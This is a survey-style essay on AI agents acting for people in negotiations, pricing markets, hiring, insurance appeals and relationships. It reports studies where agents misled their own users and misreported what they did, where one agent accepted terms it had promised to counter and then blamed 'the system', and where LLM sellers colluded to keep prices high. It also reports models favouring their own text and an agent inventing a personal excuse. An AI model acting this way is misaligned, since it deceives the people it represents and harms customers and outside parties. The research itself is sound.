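In most simulations, an agent receives instructions but cannot consult a user afterward. Pan and colleagues tested whether agents bargain differently when they can. In one condition, one side's agent could ask its user questions and needed the user's consent before closing a deal. GPT-5.6 Terra played the user.

Agents with a user earned 13.7 percent more on average than agents without one. They made bolder opening offers in some games, conceded in smaller steps and made five offers instead of three. Most of the benefit came from games about price or money. In the two games about dividing a set of items that the sides valued differently, having a user did not clearly affect the payoff. Having a user seems to help an agent claim value more than it helps both sides create it.

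It also made agents represent their users less accurately. They presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17 percent of negotiations, up from 3 percent. One user said a figure was a target, not a minimum, and warned the agent not to make it any stricter, but the agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable". If both assistants did this, two people willing to compromise could each read a series of refusals.

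Agents also misled their own users. In 14.3 percent of negotiations they misreported the talks, claimed to have done something they hadn't, or pressed the user to hurry without reason. The rate was 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. The judge was another GPT-5.6 model and may have rated Terra more leniently, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

When the user answered every question with "I'll leave it to you", the extra earnings disappeared, but agents still misled the user in 8.6 percent of negotiations. In one case, the agent promised a counteroffer, accepted the other side's terms instead and then blamed "the system". Agents may also mislead real users who approve drafts without reading them.

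The two setups differed in more than whether a user was present. An agent on its own had its user's preferences in the prompt, while an agent with a user had to ask for them, so how the user phrased them could explain part of the difference. The simulated users also never saw the messages between the agents. A tenant who reads the thread can delete "non-negotiable" before the message is sent, much as the chip traders often reduced the AI's offers.

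In a real negotiation, the person on the other side can react in ways that no simulated agent does. A simulated agent that receives a curt refusal makes another offer or ends the talks, and the researcher records a score. A landlord might show the refusal to her husband, decide that the tenant has always been difficult, and still hold it against the tenant when the heating breaks down later.

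## Tests for tacit collusion between AI agents

Two agents that bargain against each other can also collude against someone else. To show tacit collusion, a study has to find an outcome that differs from the competitive one, a strategy that sustains it, and someone who loses by it. For example, two landlords are colluding only if each keeps the rent up because the other would respond to a cut in a way that made the cut unprofitable. Matching rents are not enough evidence, since the landlords may have the same costs or have asked the same model what to charge. A researcher therefore has to find out how each landlord would respond to a cut, even if neither has ever made one.

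### Two AI sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Before each round, each agent saw both firms' prices for up to 100 past rounds, its own firm's sales and profits, and its own notes. The researchers didn't tell the agents how demand depended on price or that their competitor was an AI. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

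With a production cost of $1 per unit, the competitive price was $1.47. At that price, neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. Someone who owned both firms would charge $1.92, the monopoly price.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. The first also told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky experiments and said that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. In 21 runs with the second prompt, prices over the last 50 rounds averaged $1.69. In 21 runs with the first, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above $1.92, and the two firms' combined profits came close to the monopoly level.

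When the researchers asked agents with the first prompt whether a lower price would sell more, the agents answered yes in all 20 trials, so they didn't lack the information in the second prompt. Adding to the second prompt that early profit is better than late profit should make future punishment matter less, but the average price stayed at about $1.69. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, set an average price of $1.79 with the first prompt.

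The wording of the agents' instructions also mattered in auctions. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, so competition should have pushed their bids up to its full value. Their average profit, which came at the seller's expense, was 11.5 percent of the item's value when the instructions stressed that lower bids mean higher profits, and 0.6 percent when they stressed that higher bids win more often.

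### Would anyone punish a price cut?

High prices are hard to sustain because each firm can gain by undercutting the other. Under the experiment's demand formula, two firms that both charge $1.92 earn about $34 each per round. If one cuts its price to $1.73, it earns about $40 and the other earns $24. The cut is profitable if the other firm doesn't respond. But if the first firm returns to $1.92 and the other then charges $1.73 for a round, the first firm earns about $10 less in that round than if both had charged $1.92, which outweighs the $6 or so it gained from the cut.

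Fish and colleagues looked for this kind of punishment in the agents' notes and prices. The agents rarely mentioned price wars in their notes, but when they did, they nearly always recommended avoiding one. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers reset runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 4 cents, and they fell by about the same amount when the sentence was about undercutting instead. In the ordinary runs, agents also tended to follow each other's prices. If a competitor's price was 10 cents lower, an agent with the first prompt charged about 1 cent less in the next round.

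The replaced notes are good evidence that a plan to avoid price wars keeps prices up, but they don't show that the other agent would have started one. Following a competitor's price isn't necessarily punishment. Tran and Yu (2026) report in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that, in the same kind of market, a firm that cares only about its current profit would follow a price cut by 29 to 44 percent. They also found that an agent instructed to care only about the current round still tended to follow its competitor's last price.

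Tran and Yu tested for punishment directly. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for a round, and compared the other agent's later prices in the two versions. GPT-5.2 matched a 10 percent cut in full. A firm interested only in current profit would have cut its price much less. GPT-5.2 was the only one of nine untrained models that punished cuts. Several others wrote about price wars but never started one.

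Even GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight markets. Its average profit was 14 percent above the competitive level, a difference that was not statistically significant. The figure in Fish and colleagues' longer runs was 22 percent, so the two studies' profit results are closer than their titles suggest.

AI agents can also charge similarly high prices whether or not they punish price cuts. Tran and Yu trained a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, separately against two competitors. It learned to keep its price high but ignore cuts when the competitor copied its last price, and to match cuts when the competitor often undercut it. When each version then played a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about 50 percent more than under competition. Only the pair that matched cuts could make a 10 percent cut unprofitable, and only in four of nine training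 runs.

This difference matters for anyone trying to bring prices down. A seller that starts undercutting the others can keep the extra customers if nobody punishes the cut, but may soon be worse off if the others do.

### How easily the high prices disappear

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), sellers running on the open model DeepSeek-R1 also kept prices high, but much less so when they differed in certain ways, such as how patient they were. Patient agents had instructions to prioritize long-run profit, while short-sighted ones had instructions to prioritize immediate profit.

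| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The difference in model size had almost no effect because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. Giving two sellers different models may therefore not be enough to restore competition. These figures measure only prices, so they can't show whether either seller would have punished the other for cutting its price.

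How a seller sets up its agent also affects whether prices stay high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market where every customer buys from the cheapest seller, which normally drives prices down to cost. Agents kept prices high against each other when they saw the full price history and set a new price every round. They moved towards the competitive price when they saw only a summary of their own results and revised a spread of possible prices about every 25 rounds. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" because of its legal meaning.

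Agents can also avoid competing by selling different products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products their firms would sell, and they divided the market between them.

### A taste for AI-written text

Two assistants might also favour each other without any threat of punishment, because models tend to choose text written by models. In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. On average, they picked the model-described item more often than people did. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports that models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 percent of the time, depending on which model was choosing, while people chose them only 36 percent of the time.

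AI-written descriptions might be better than human ones. In the 2024 preprint, people also chose GPT-4's abstracts for research papers 60 percent of the time, so quality could explain part of that result. Quality is a less convincing explanation for the product results, because people preferred the human descriptions. In a reply to critics, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) add that the human descriptions came from real shopping sites, whose sellers often hire professional writers.

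Żatuchin found no clear sign that models preferred text from the same model to text from other models. The estimated difference of 1.9 percentage points could easily be chance, though the data can't rule out an effect of up to about 4 points. Research on hiring does suggest such a preference. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied models that screen résumés applicants may have polished with AI. An earlier version of their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), reports that models preferred résumés they had written to those written by people or other models, even when the researchers controlled for quality.

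A landlord who asks her assistant to rank applicants could therefore turn away a good tenant who wrote his own letter. That would hurt him, and perhaps her too. But the assistants haven't colluded, because neither is responding to anything the other might do.

### Playing against a copy

Two copies of a model might also cooperate because each predicts that the other will make the same choice. In the adoption game, suppose one party believes that the other will make the same choice with probability *s*, and will otherwise adopt an assistant. Going without an assistant is then worth 10*s* + 6(1 − *s*). Adopting one is worth 8, because the other party then adopts in either case. Going without is therefore better if *s* is above 0.5. Philosophers dispute this reasoning, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

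Some models nevertheless behave this way. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 percent, then had them play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Six models never cooperated at 0 percent and always did at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated at any level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent similarity, but never above that. Some models cooperated even when the researchers said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

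The effect can also depend on small changes in the instructions. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models decide how many of 10 points to put into a shared pot each round, and falsely told some of them that they were playing against themselves. When both players were told to be selfish, the false statement raised average contributions by 2 to 3.3 points. After the researchers reworded the instructions, stopped repeating who the opponent was and stopped asking for reasons, the change ranged from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 0.5. In a later test where models actually played copies of themselves, the effect again varied by model and instructions.

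### What collusion would mean in one conversation

Pricing agents can collude while doing what their users want, because the firms that use them gain at their customers' expense. Assistants for a landlord and a tenant work for opposing sides, so to collude they would have to harm their own users or someone outside the conversation. A short exchange about a flat also gives them little chance to establish a pattern or punish a departure from it.

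The assistants might settle early to finish the task. Suppose they agree on $2,000 after two messages and never discuss the two-year lease that would add $40 a month to the joint gain. Both parties lose, and the assistants perhaps gain only a result that their training rewarded. If each assistant would have stopped early whatever the other did, this is a shared bad habit. It is collusion only if each holds back because the other would penalize further bargaining. The closest evidence is mildly reassuring. In Liang and Xu's simulated negotiations, the strongest models took more rounds than the weakest and found nearly all of the joint gain.

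If both assistants come from the same company, they might favour that company's interests. For example, both could recommend its $30-a-month rent-payment service to a landlord and tenant who could use a free bank transfer. Clients can lose out in a similar way when one estate agent represents both the buyer and the seller. The assistants wouldn't need to coordinate, since the company could give both the same instruction. The tenant would also lose a safeguard, because an independent assistant might have mentioned the free transfer.

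The assistants could also serve both users well at a third person's expense. Suppose the tenant's flatmate pays half the rent but isn't in the chat. Instead of a monthly rent of $2,000, the assistants agree on $2,080 with a parking space, which is worth $60 a month to the tenant and costs the landlord $10. The landlord gains $70 and the tenant gains $20, while the flatmate, who doesn't drive, pays $40 more. The closest parallel is the auction experiment, where the two bidders gained at the seller's expense. But the landlord and tenant agree openly, so the tacit part would be both assistants' habit of never mentioning the flatmate. People negotiating without AI might do the same.

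The experiments described here tested sellers, bidders, judges of text and players of abstract games, not personal assistants working for two people in conversation, so they don't directly support any of these three kinds of collusion. There is good evidence that AI sellers can keep prices high, and some evidence that they punish price cuts. Applying these findings to a landlord's and a tenant's assistants is an inference, and a weak one where the assistants would have to work against their own users.

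### An experiment that could find it

A direct test could use the rent negotiation, with the lease, the parking space and the paid service all available. A flatmate outside the chat would receive real money that depended on the deal. Researchers would randomly give an assistant to neither party, one or both. When both had one, the assistants would run on the same model or different models. They would then measure what the flatmate lost, what the company earned, and how much each party lost compared with the best deal available to both.

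The experiment needs every combination of models. Comparing one same-model pair with one mixed pair would be misleading, because some models cooperate more with everyone. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models cooperated in 69 to 72 percent of prisoner's dilemma choices, while Google's cooperated in 8 to 57 percent. The invented figures below show the flatmate's monthly loss in two possible outcomes.

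| Landlord's and tenant's assistants | Model A is careless with everyone | Matching models do extra harm |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | $30 | $30 |
| B and B | $10 | $10 |
| A and B | $20 | $5 |
| B and A | $20 | $5 |

In the middle column, same-model and mixed pairs both cost the flatmate an average of $20, so matching makes no difference. In the right-hand column, same-model pairs cost the flatmate an average of $20 and mixed pairs $5. Testing more models would help more than running many repetitions with a few. In Żatuchin's calculations for a similar grid, a test with eight models and 200 trials per combination could detect a five-point effect about as reliably as one with five models and 3,000 trials per combination.

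The researchers should also vary what they tell the assistants about each other, since Long and Teplica changed models' behaviour just by telling them that they faced themselves. Otherwise, the researchers could mistake the effect of an assistant's belief that the other is a copy for the effect of the two sharing a model.

Extra harm from matching models wouldn't prove collusion. To test for a collusive strategy, the researchers could adapt Tran and Yu's method by copying a simulated conversation and inserting a message in which the tenant's assistant asks how the deal would affect the flatmate. Real people can't repeat a conversation from the same point, so in their case the researchers could insert the message in a random half of the negotiations. If the landlord's assistant answers the question and adjusts the deal, better instructions for one assistant might be enough to protect the flatmate.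 If it withdraws the parking space and demands a higher rent, the tenant has a reason not to let his assistant ask again.

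## What is seen in everyday use

Outside experiments, nobody assigns assistants at random, and the records usually cover only one side of a conversation. A job site can record which applicants used its writing tool, but not which employers pasted the cover letters into a chatbot. A wife can describe what her husband's ChatGPT wrote about her, but she may not mention whether she used a chatbot herself. In most everyday settings, AI use on both sides is therefore an assumption, though sometimes a fairly safe one.

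### Couples who ask a chatbot

Almost half of Generation Z use AI for dating advice, according to a survey by Match Group, the owner of Tinder and Hinge (cited in Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said*, 2025). If young people paired off without regard to AI use, both partners would be users in nearly a quarter of couples. The true share could be higher because partners pick up each other's habits, but the survey did not measure couples. In the UK, one adult in six has chosen a chatbot's advice over a friend's (Ingham, 2026, *One in six Brits have chosen an AI chatbot over a friend*).

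Both surveys come from companies with something to sell. The greeting-card seller thortful ran the British one. *AI chatbots are helping people talk with dating partners* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Hinge offers AI-powered conversation starters, so two people who match can both get help from the same company before they meet. Hinge's director of relationship science advises against copying and pasting a chatbot's messages.

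China Youth Daily's *超七成受访者曾被AI“哄”得很舒服* (2026) reports on an online survey of 1,334 people in China. Asked whether an AI had ever flattered them into feeling good, 74.8 percent said yes. According to the newspaper's subheading, 73.4 percent think such flattery reduces people's ability to empathise, negotiate and work through arguments, but about two-thirds of that group chose "possibly, but with little effect". Of all respondents, 45.7 percent agreed that AI makes people surer that they are right in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship, while 25.6 percent disagreed and the rest weren't sure. These are opinions about people in general, so they can't show how anyone behaved after a quarrel.

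One woman in the Chinese report, given the pseudonym Liu Neng, asked an AI about a quarrel with her boyfriend, and it criticised him. When she asked the same question from his point of view, it criticised her, in terms she found unfair. The same thing happened when she described refusing a friend a loan. The refusal hadn't harmed the friendship, but she thought it might have if she and her friend had each asked an AI and believed the answer. Her test resembles the paired stories in *ELEPHANT*, but with a real relationship instead of a Reddit post. She was the only person who read the two one-sided answers.

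People also hide their use of AI. *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes a box that the artist Olivia Tai set up in San Francisco, New York and Denver for anonymous confessions about AI. One person had used ChatGPT for every text to a boyfriend. Another wrote, "I used AI to win an argument." We can't tell from the notes whether the boyfriend or the person who lost the argument had an assistant too.

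In the same story, the consumer researcher Danielle Hass describes experiments in which people imagined using AI for a personal message. Those who had used AI before felt as guilty as those who hadn't. Scott Claessens, of the University of Bristol, adds that people see AI users as lazier and less trustworthy, even when the users are open about it. Both findings suggest that suspicion may not fade once everyone has an assistant. However, the young adults whom Wan and Hwang interviewed mostly saw a partner's use of AI as a sign of effort. They were thinking of advice on what to do, while Hass asked about having AI write the message.

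### Chatbot output in a marital argument

The most alarming accounts come from *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages*, a 2025 article by Harrison Dupré on the news site Futurism. Dupré spoke to more than a dozen people who said a chatbot had played a key part in ending a marriage or long relationship. Nearly all were in the middle of a divorce. The article also drew on chat logs, recordings and court records.

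In one recording, a woman driving with her wife and their two young children asks ChatGPT to judge the marriage aloud. The chatbot describes the wife's request not to argue in front of the children as "avoidance through boundaries". Another woman's husband answered her complaints with pages of ChatGPT text defending him. She told him to stop, but said she would gladly hear what he had learned in his own words. One man's estranged wife now writes to him about childcare almost entirely in text he recognises as ChatGPT's.

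These accounts mostly describe one spouse using a chatbot and the other receiving the output, so they can't show two assistants escalating a conflict. They do show why the other spouse might want an assistant too. The woman who received the long messages said that her husband's tool could "create 30 pages in a heartbeat". At 300 words a page, that would take her about 36 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. She could have asked her own assistant to summarize the messages and draft a reply. Instead, she refused to read any more. If others do the same, people may usually respond to a partner's assistant by ending the conversation, which is bad for the marriage but doesn't lead to escalation between two assistants.

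Case reports like these can't establish that the chatbot caused the divorces. Suppose a million married people discuss their marriages with a chatbot, and 2 percent of them would have divorced within a year anyway. A journalist could then find 20,000 people who divorced after these conversations, even if the chatbot had no effect. People whose marriages are failing also have more reason to ask for advice. Harrison Dupré acknowledges that some of the relationships may really have been bad and that the advice to leave may have been sound. Each account also usually comes from only one person, who is often in a custody dispute with the person they describe.

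The accounts also can't show how common such cases are, because reports of breakups leave out couples whom a chatbot helped. The journalist in the Michigan Public story tried ChatGPT as a counsellor with her boyfriend's agreement. She uploaded a transcript of one of their conversations, and although it contained both people's words, the chatbot sided with her. When she later asked what was missing on her own side, she found the answer accurate. The couple felt that the chatbot had defused some of their disagreements. They shared one chatbot, so this wasn't a test of two assistants, but it shows that a chatbot's answer can depend heavily on what it is asked.

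### What happened to cover letters

Hiring has much better data. On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs and freelancers bid for them with a price and a letter. In April 2023 the site launched a tool that writes a letter for a particular job with one click. Employers couldn't see who had used it. Cui and colleagues analysed 5.8 million bids on about 114,000 jobs from the months before and after the launch. They measured how well each letter was tailored by comparing its distinctive words with those in the job post.

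Before the launch, freelancers with better-tailored letters were more likely to get a callback (on this site, a private chat with the employer). Afterwards, tailoring's link to callbacks weakened by 52 percent, and its link to getting the job disappeared. Employers who had already hired through the site discounted tailored letters more than newcomers did (51 percent against 29).

Only about one letter in six was written with the tool, but the discount also applied to the others. Their link with callbacks weakened by 36 percent, compared with 70 percent for letters written with the tool. Some people who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT instead. Others presumably spent as long on their letters as before but benefited less from them. Sincere writers in the apology example from game theory lose in the same way when readers can no longer tell how much effort a letter took.

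Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on the same site and used a language model to rate how closely each letter fitted the job. Before AI tools spread, a letter that fitted one standard deviation better than average improved a freelancer's chances as much as bidding $26 less, a large amount when bids ranged from $30 to $250. After the tools spread, employers were willing to pay much less extra for a freelancer with such a letter. This was reasonable, because the letters had also stopped predicting whether the freelancer would complete the job successfully.

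Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from data on the earlier period, then removed the letters from it to work out who would lose.

| Result in the simulated market | Change when letters carry no information |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of freelancers | 19% less often |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | 14% more often |
| Average wage | 5% lower |
| Freelancers' total gain, after their costs | 4% lower |
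| Employers' total gain | less than 1% higher |

Employers hire less able freelancers but also pay less, so they end up about as well off as before. The more able freelancers are worse off, because they tend to charge more and can no longer show why they are worth it.

Galdin and Silbert's 19 percent figure comes from their simulation of an extreme case, though other researchers sometimes cite it as an observed result. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs in the months after the launch. The two results are compatible because freelancers still wrote most letters without the tool, and totals can stay the same even if weaker freelancers replace good ones.

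When choosing whom to contact, employers began giving 22 percent more weight to a freelancer's reputation score, which reflects past reviews. A score is harder to fake than a letter, but it may not help much. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything an employer could see about freelancers apart from their letters and bids, including their reputation, explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. Skilled newcomers are worst placed, because they have no reviews and employers now discount their letters.

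Editing the AI's draft carefully may still have helped. Most people sent the draft with little or no change, but the same freelancer was more likely to get an offer after spending longer than usual editing. Each standard deviation of extra editing time was associated with an increase in the chance of an offer equal to about two-thirds of the average rate for AI-assisted letters. However, people may edit longest when they are well suited to a job, so the editing may not explain the whole increase.

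### When software also reads the letters

Neither study of Freelancer.com recorded whether employers used AI to read the letters. A field experiment by Wiles and Horton may have covered AI use on both sides, but researchers describe it differently. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) say in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* that it gave AI to both sides of a job market and led to more applications without better matching. Cui and colleagues describe it as a study of AI help for employers writing job posts, which would mean it documents AI on only one side, and say it led to more posts but no more matches.

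Pagan and colleagues simulated hiring with AI on both sides, using real CVs and job descriptions. For each of ten jobs, eleven models wrote letters for 50 candidates, half of them a strong match and half a moderate one. Nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10.

The screening models agreed closely on which candidates were good, but they also scored some writing models' letters higher than others. Letters from the highest-scoring writing model were 0.45 points above average when the screening models saw only the letter, but only 0.12 points above when they also saw the CV. The two lowest-scoring writing models were small ones that people can run free on their own computers. Some models also gave higher scores to their own letters. This preference was strongest in DeepSeek V4 Flash and absent in Claude Haiku 4.5.

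The researchers then gave strong candidates one writing model and weaker candidates another. In the worst combination, about two in 25 strong candidates lost their place to weaker ones solely because of the choice of model. The effect is modest, and most combinations did less harm. But applicants can't avoid it, because employers rarely announce which model they use, and employers don't find out that they have lost a better candidate.

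A firm could also keep asking for letters that no longer help it choose between applicants. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) models an employer that commits to a hiring rule and applicants who adjust their materials to suit it. The rule that is best for the employer can place a heavy burden on applicants, which the employer does not share, even when their materials no longer improve its choice. The paper also notes that AI can improve or impair the evaluation of applicants, depending on how it changes the applications of people with different expertise.

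### Insurers' software and AI-written appeals

In American health care, there is good evidence that insurers and health care providers both use AI, but not that both sides have used it in the same case. Insurers often require prior authorisation, which means a doctor must get a treatment approved before the insurer will pay for it. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 37 percent of large insurers used AI for prior authorisation and 44 percent for deciding claims. Hospitals and doctors have AI tools that collect records, fill in forms and draft appeals. Start-ups now file appeals for patients too, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*.

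Celine Gounder's *The “AI vs AI” Era of Medical Claims* describes how a hospital's AI turns a visit into notes and billing codes, which the insurer's AI then reviews. Someone involved in a single case may not know that both sides used AI. Fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors and hospitals when they have used it.

The best figures on volume come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's own Medicare. AHA's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* reports that these plans made nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions that year and denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials (roughly 470,000), and the insurer changed its decision in 80.7 percent of those appeals (roughly 380,000). Nobody challenged the other denials,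 which numbered about 3.6 million.

Making appeals easier could therefore do a lot of good. If insurers had reversed the unappealed denials at half the rate of the appealed ones, nearly 1.5 million more requests would have succeeded. The real number might be even lower, because people probably appeal the strongest cases first.

There was no sign of a surge in AI-written appeals by 2024. In Medicare Advantage, the share of prior authorization denials that were appealed rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.7 percent in 2023 but had levelled off two years after ChatGPT's release, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Appeals against denied claims are rarer. In the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, people appealed fewer than 1 percent of denied claims in 2024, and insurers upheld 66 percent of the denials that were appealed,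 according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* gives a denial rate of 12 percent in Medicare Advantage for 2025, and Becker's *Where prior authorization stands* reports that 67 percent of appeals succeeded that year. The 2025 figures can't be compared with those for 2024 to judge whether insurers became stricter, because they come from a new set of disclosures and the denial rate covers only standard requests at the largest insurers.

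None of these figures separates cases with AI from cases without it. Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* notes that the data needed to tell whether AI improves or worsens outcomes isn't public. Insurers hold most of this data.

Mello and colleagues describe one way AI on both sides could cause harm that nobody intends. Some tools use an insurer's past decisions to predict which denials it is likely to reverse. Suppose an insurer rejects nearly all appeals over a certain scan. A hospital's tool gives such appeals a 10 percent chance of success, so the staff stop filing them. The insurer saves money and has an incentive to keep denying the scan. Hospital and insurer both save work, but the patient, who takes no part in the exchange, doesn't get the scan. This is a prediction based on incentives, and researchers haven't measured it, but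 it is closer to the harm in the flatmate example than anything else in everyday use.

### Personal agents that contact each other

Some products are designed to have AI on both sides. In *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, Hylak (2026) discusses personal agents such as Instinct, which can contact another user's agent. In September 2026, one user, Aaron Via, posted that he had told his Instinct to ask his sister's for her Netflix code, and joked that he never had to talk to his family again. Another user, Luba Yudasina, asked her Instinct to plan a surprise with her boyfriend's agent, but her boyfriend's agent texted him, apparently about the surprise.

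These two social media posts don't establish how often agents give away information, and the sister may have been happy to share the code. Hylak's explanation of the problem is more useful than the examples. An ordinary app protects private data with a fixed rule. When someone asks to see their emails, the database returns only their own rows, whatever the AI does. That rule can't settle what one person's agent should tell another's. A flatmate's agent might reasonably ask whether Hylak has bought dish soap lately. To answer, his agent needs access to his orders, which would also let it answer a question about the most embarrassing thing he has ever bought.

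Asking the user each time would be safer, but Hylak expects people to tire of the requests and switch them off. That leaves the decision to the agent. He suggests giving different jobs to different agents, so that one used for therapy, for example, cannot message a colleague.

Little has been published about companies that use AI agents to bargain with suppliers' agents. The best documented trial with real goods is still Project Deal, in which agents traded the belongings of Anthropic employees. In the market whose deals counted, the agents completed 186 sales from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. Afterwards, 46 percent of the employees said they would pay for such a service. The sales averaged about $22, so the owners probably would not have sold many of these items if they had had to write the advertisements and haggle themselves. This is a guess, because the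 trial had no market run by people for comparison.

An agent in the trial also made up a personal detail, which is almost the reverse of leaking one. While arranging for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, it explained its slow reply by saying that life had been busy since a house move that never happened. Colleagues can clear this up when they meet the next day, but if a tenant's agent told a landlord the same thing, the landlord might reasonably start looking for a new tenant.

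### Where AI saves work and where it adds to it

The savings are most plausible where both sides want the same result. Medicare Advantage plans approve more than nine in ten requests, and for the simplest of these, a hospital's software could send the records and an insurer's software could approve the request. Mello and colleagues consider such cases well suited to automation. Someone with a spare bike and a colleague who needs one also want the same result.

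Freelancers who use the writing tool also save time, so the market for cover letters differs somewhat from the New Jersey wage disputes, where both sides paid for lawyers and ended up about where they had started. But employers, who received about 51 bids for each job in Cui and colleagues' data, now have less information for choosing which to read closely. This hurts the freelancers whose letters used to set them apart.

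More effort for no gain is easiest to see in the marriages where one person generates pages that the other can't face reading, though nobody has measured it there. The same could happen in insurance if hospitals buy software to overturn denials and insurers buy software to defend them, with both spending more to reach the same decisions. But it is a real gain when somebody finally appeals a wrongful denial, and the public figures don't show whether such gains outweigh the extra spending.

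In insurance and in families, people outside the exchange have the least protection. One husband told Harrison Dupré that his ten-year-old son had heard his parents arguing and texted them both to ask them not to divorce. The boy's mother gave the message to ChatGPT and asked it for a reply.

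## Trials of remedies

Instead of each using a partisan assistant, which may make the conversation worse, two people could share one that takes neither side. The couple who uploaded a transcript of their conversation to one chatbot were trying something like this. Researchers have compared shared AI mediators with human mediators and with no mediator, but none of the main trials compared them with two partisan assistants, the arrangement they would replace.

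### One mediator for both people

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator for political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five. Each person privately wrote a paragraph on the question. One language model drafted possible group statements, a second predicted how each member would rank them, and the system put forward the drafts that did best in this simulated election. The members, who never spoke to each other directly, ranked those drafts, criticised the winner in private and received revised versions.

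In 75 of the groups, a randomly chosen member also wrote statements, with a cash bonus for each one the others preferred. The others chose the AI's statement 56 percent of the time. Groups also ended up less divided, as measured by the gap between the percentages of members on each side of a proposal. A four-to-one split is a gap of 60 percentage points, and a wider gap means more agreement. On average, the gap grew by about 8 points after AI mediation but didn't change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions.

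The human mediators were amateurs, so the 56 percent doesn't show that the AI would beat a professional. An exploratory analysis found that views also converged when the group preferred the human's statement. The procedure itself, in which somebody hears each side in private and then proposes words that everyone can accept, may therefore explain much of the convergence.

The procedure would need changes to work for two people. In an election with two voters, one draft beats another only if both prefer it. The vote can eliminate drafts that both people like less than some alternative, but it can't choose between a draft that favours the landlord and one that favours the tenant. People who endorse a statement about the voting age also take on no obligation, whereas a tenant who agrees to $2,000 in rent has to pay it every month.

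In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) simulated a more realistic quarrel. They had 164 people play an online seller whose customer claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. Each side had posted a bad review of the other, and they argued over a refund, the reviews and an apology. Each chat had a GPT-5 mediator, a paid amateur mediator or no mediator. The mediators watched the chat and could step in after any message.

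After the AI stepped in, negative emotion in the seller's messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. It didn't fall significantly after human mediators stepped in, or at the points in unmediated chats where the AI would have stepped in. The AI suggested a trade at 38 percent of its opportunities, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators. When the two sides cared about different things, disputes with an AI mediator tended to produce a larger joint gain than those with a human one, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

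But calmer messages didn't clearly lead to more settlements. Someone walked away in 47 percent of the disputes with an AI mediator, 58 percent with a human one and 54 percent with none, and differences of that size could easily be chance. Every customer was also an AI, though the sellers learned this only afterwards. The trial therefore couldn't measure whether a human customer would stay upset after the argument.

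### What a mediator has to know, and why a party may refuse one

Hale and Gratch's mediators could see how much each side cared about each issue. A mediator for the landlord and tenant would need similar information, because it can't propose the two-year lease without knowing that she gains more from it than he loses. Each party would have to tell the mediator things they would hide from the other.

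The mediator doesn't have to pass all of this on. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) varied what AI negotiators knew about each other. When two agents traded goods, GPT-6 Sol achieved 97.7 percent of the possible joint gain if each agent knew only how the other ranked the goods, and 90.8 percent if it knew the exact value the other placed on each. Knowing exact values led some agents to propose trades that increased their own share but reduced the total. Claude Sonnet 5 did better with exact values, rising from 72.1 to 85.6 percent.

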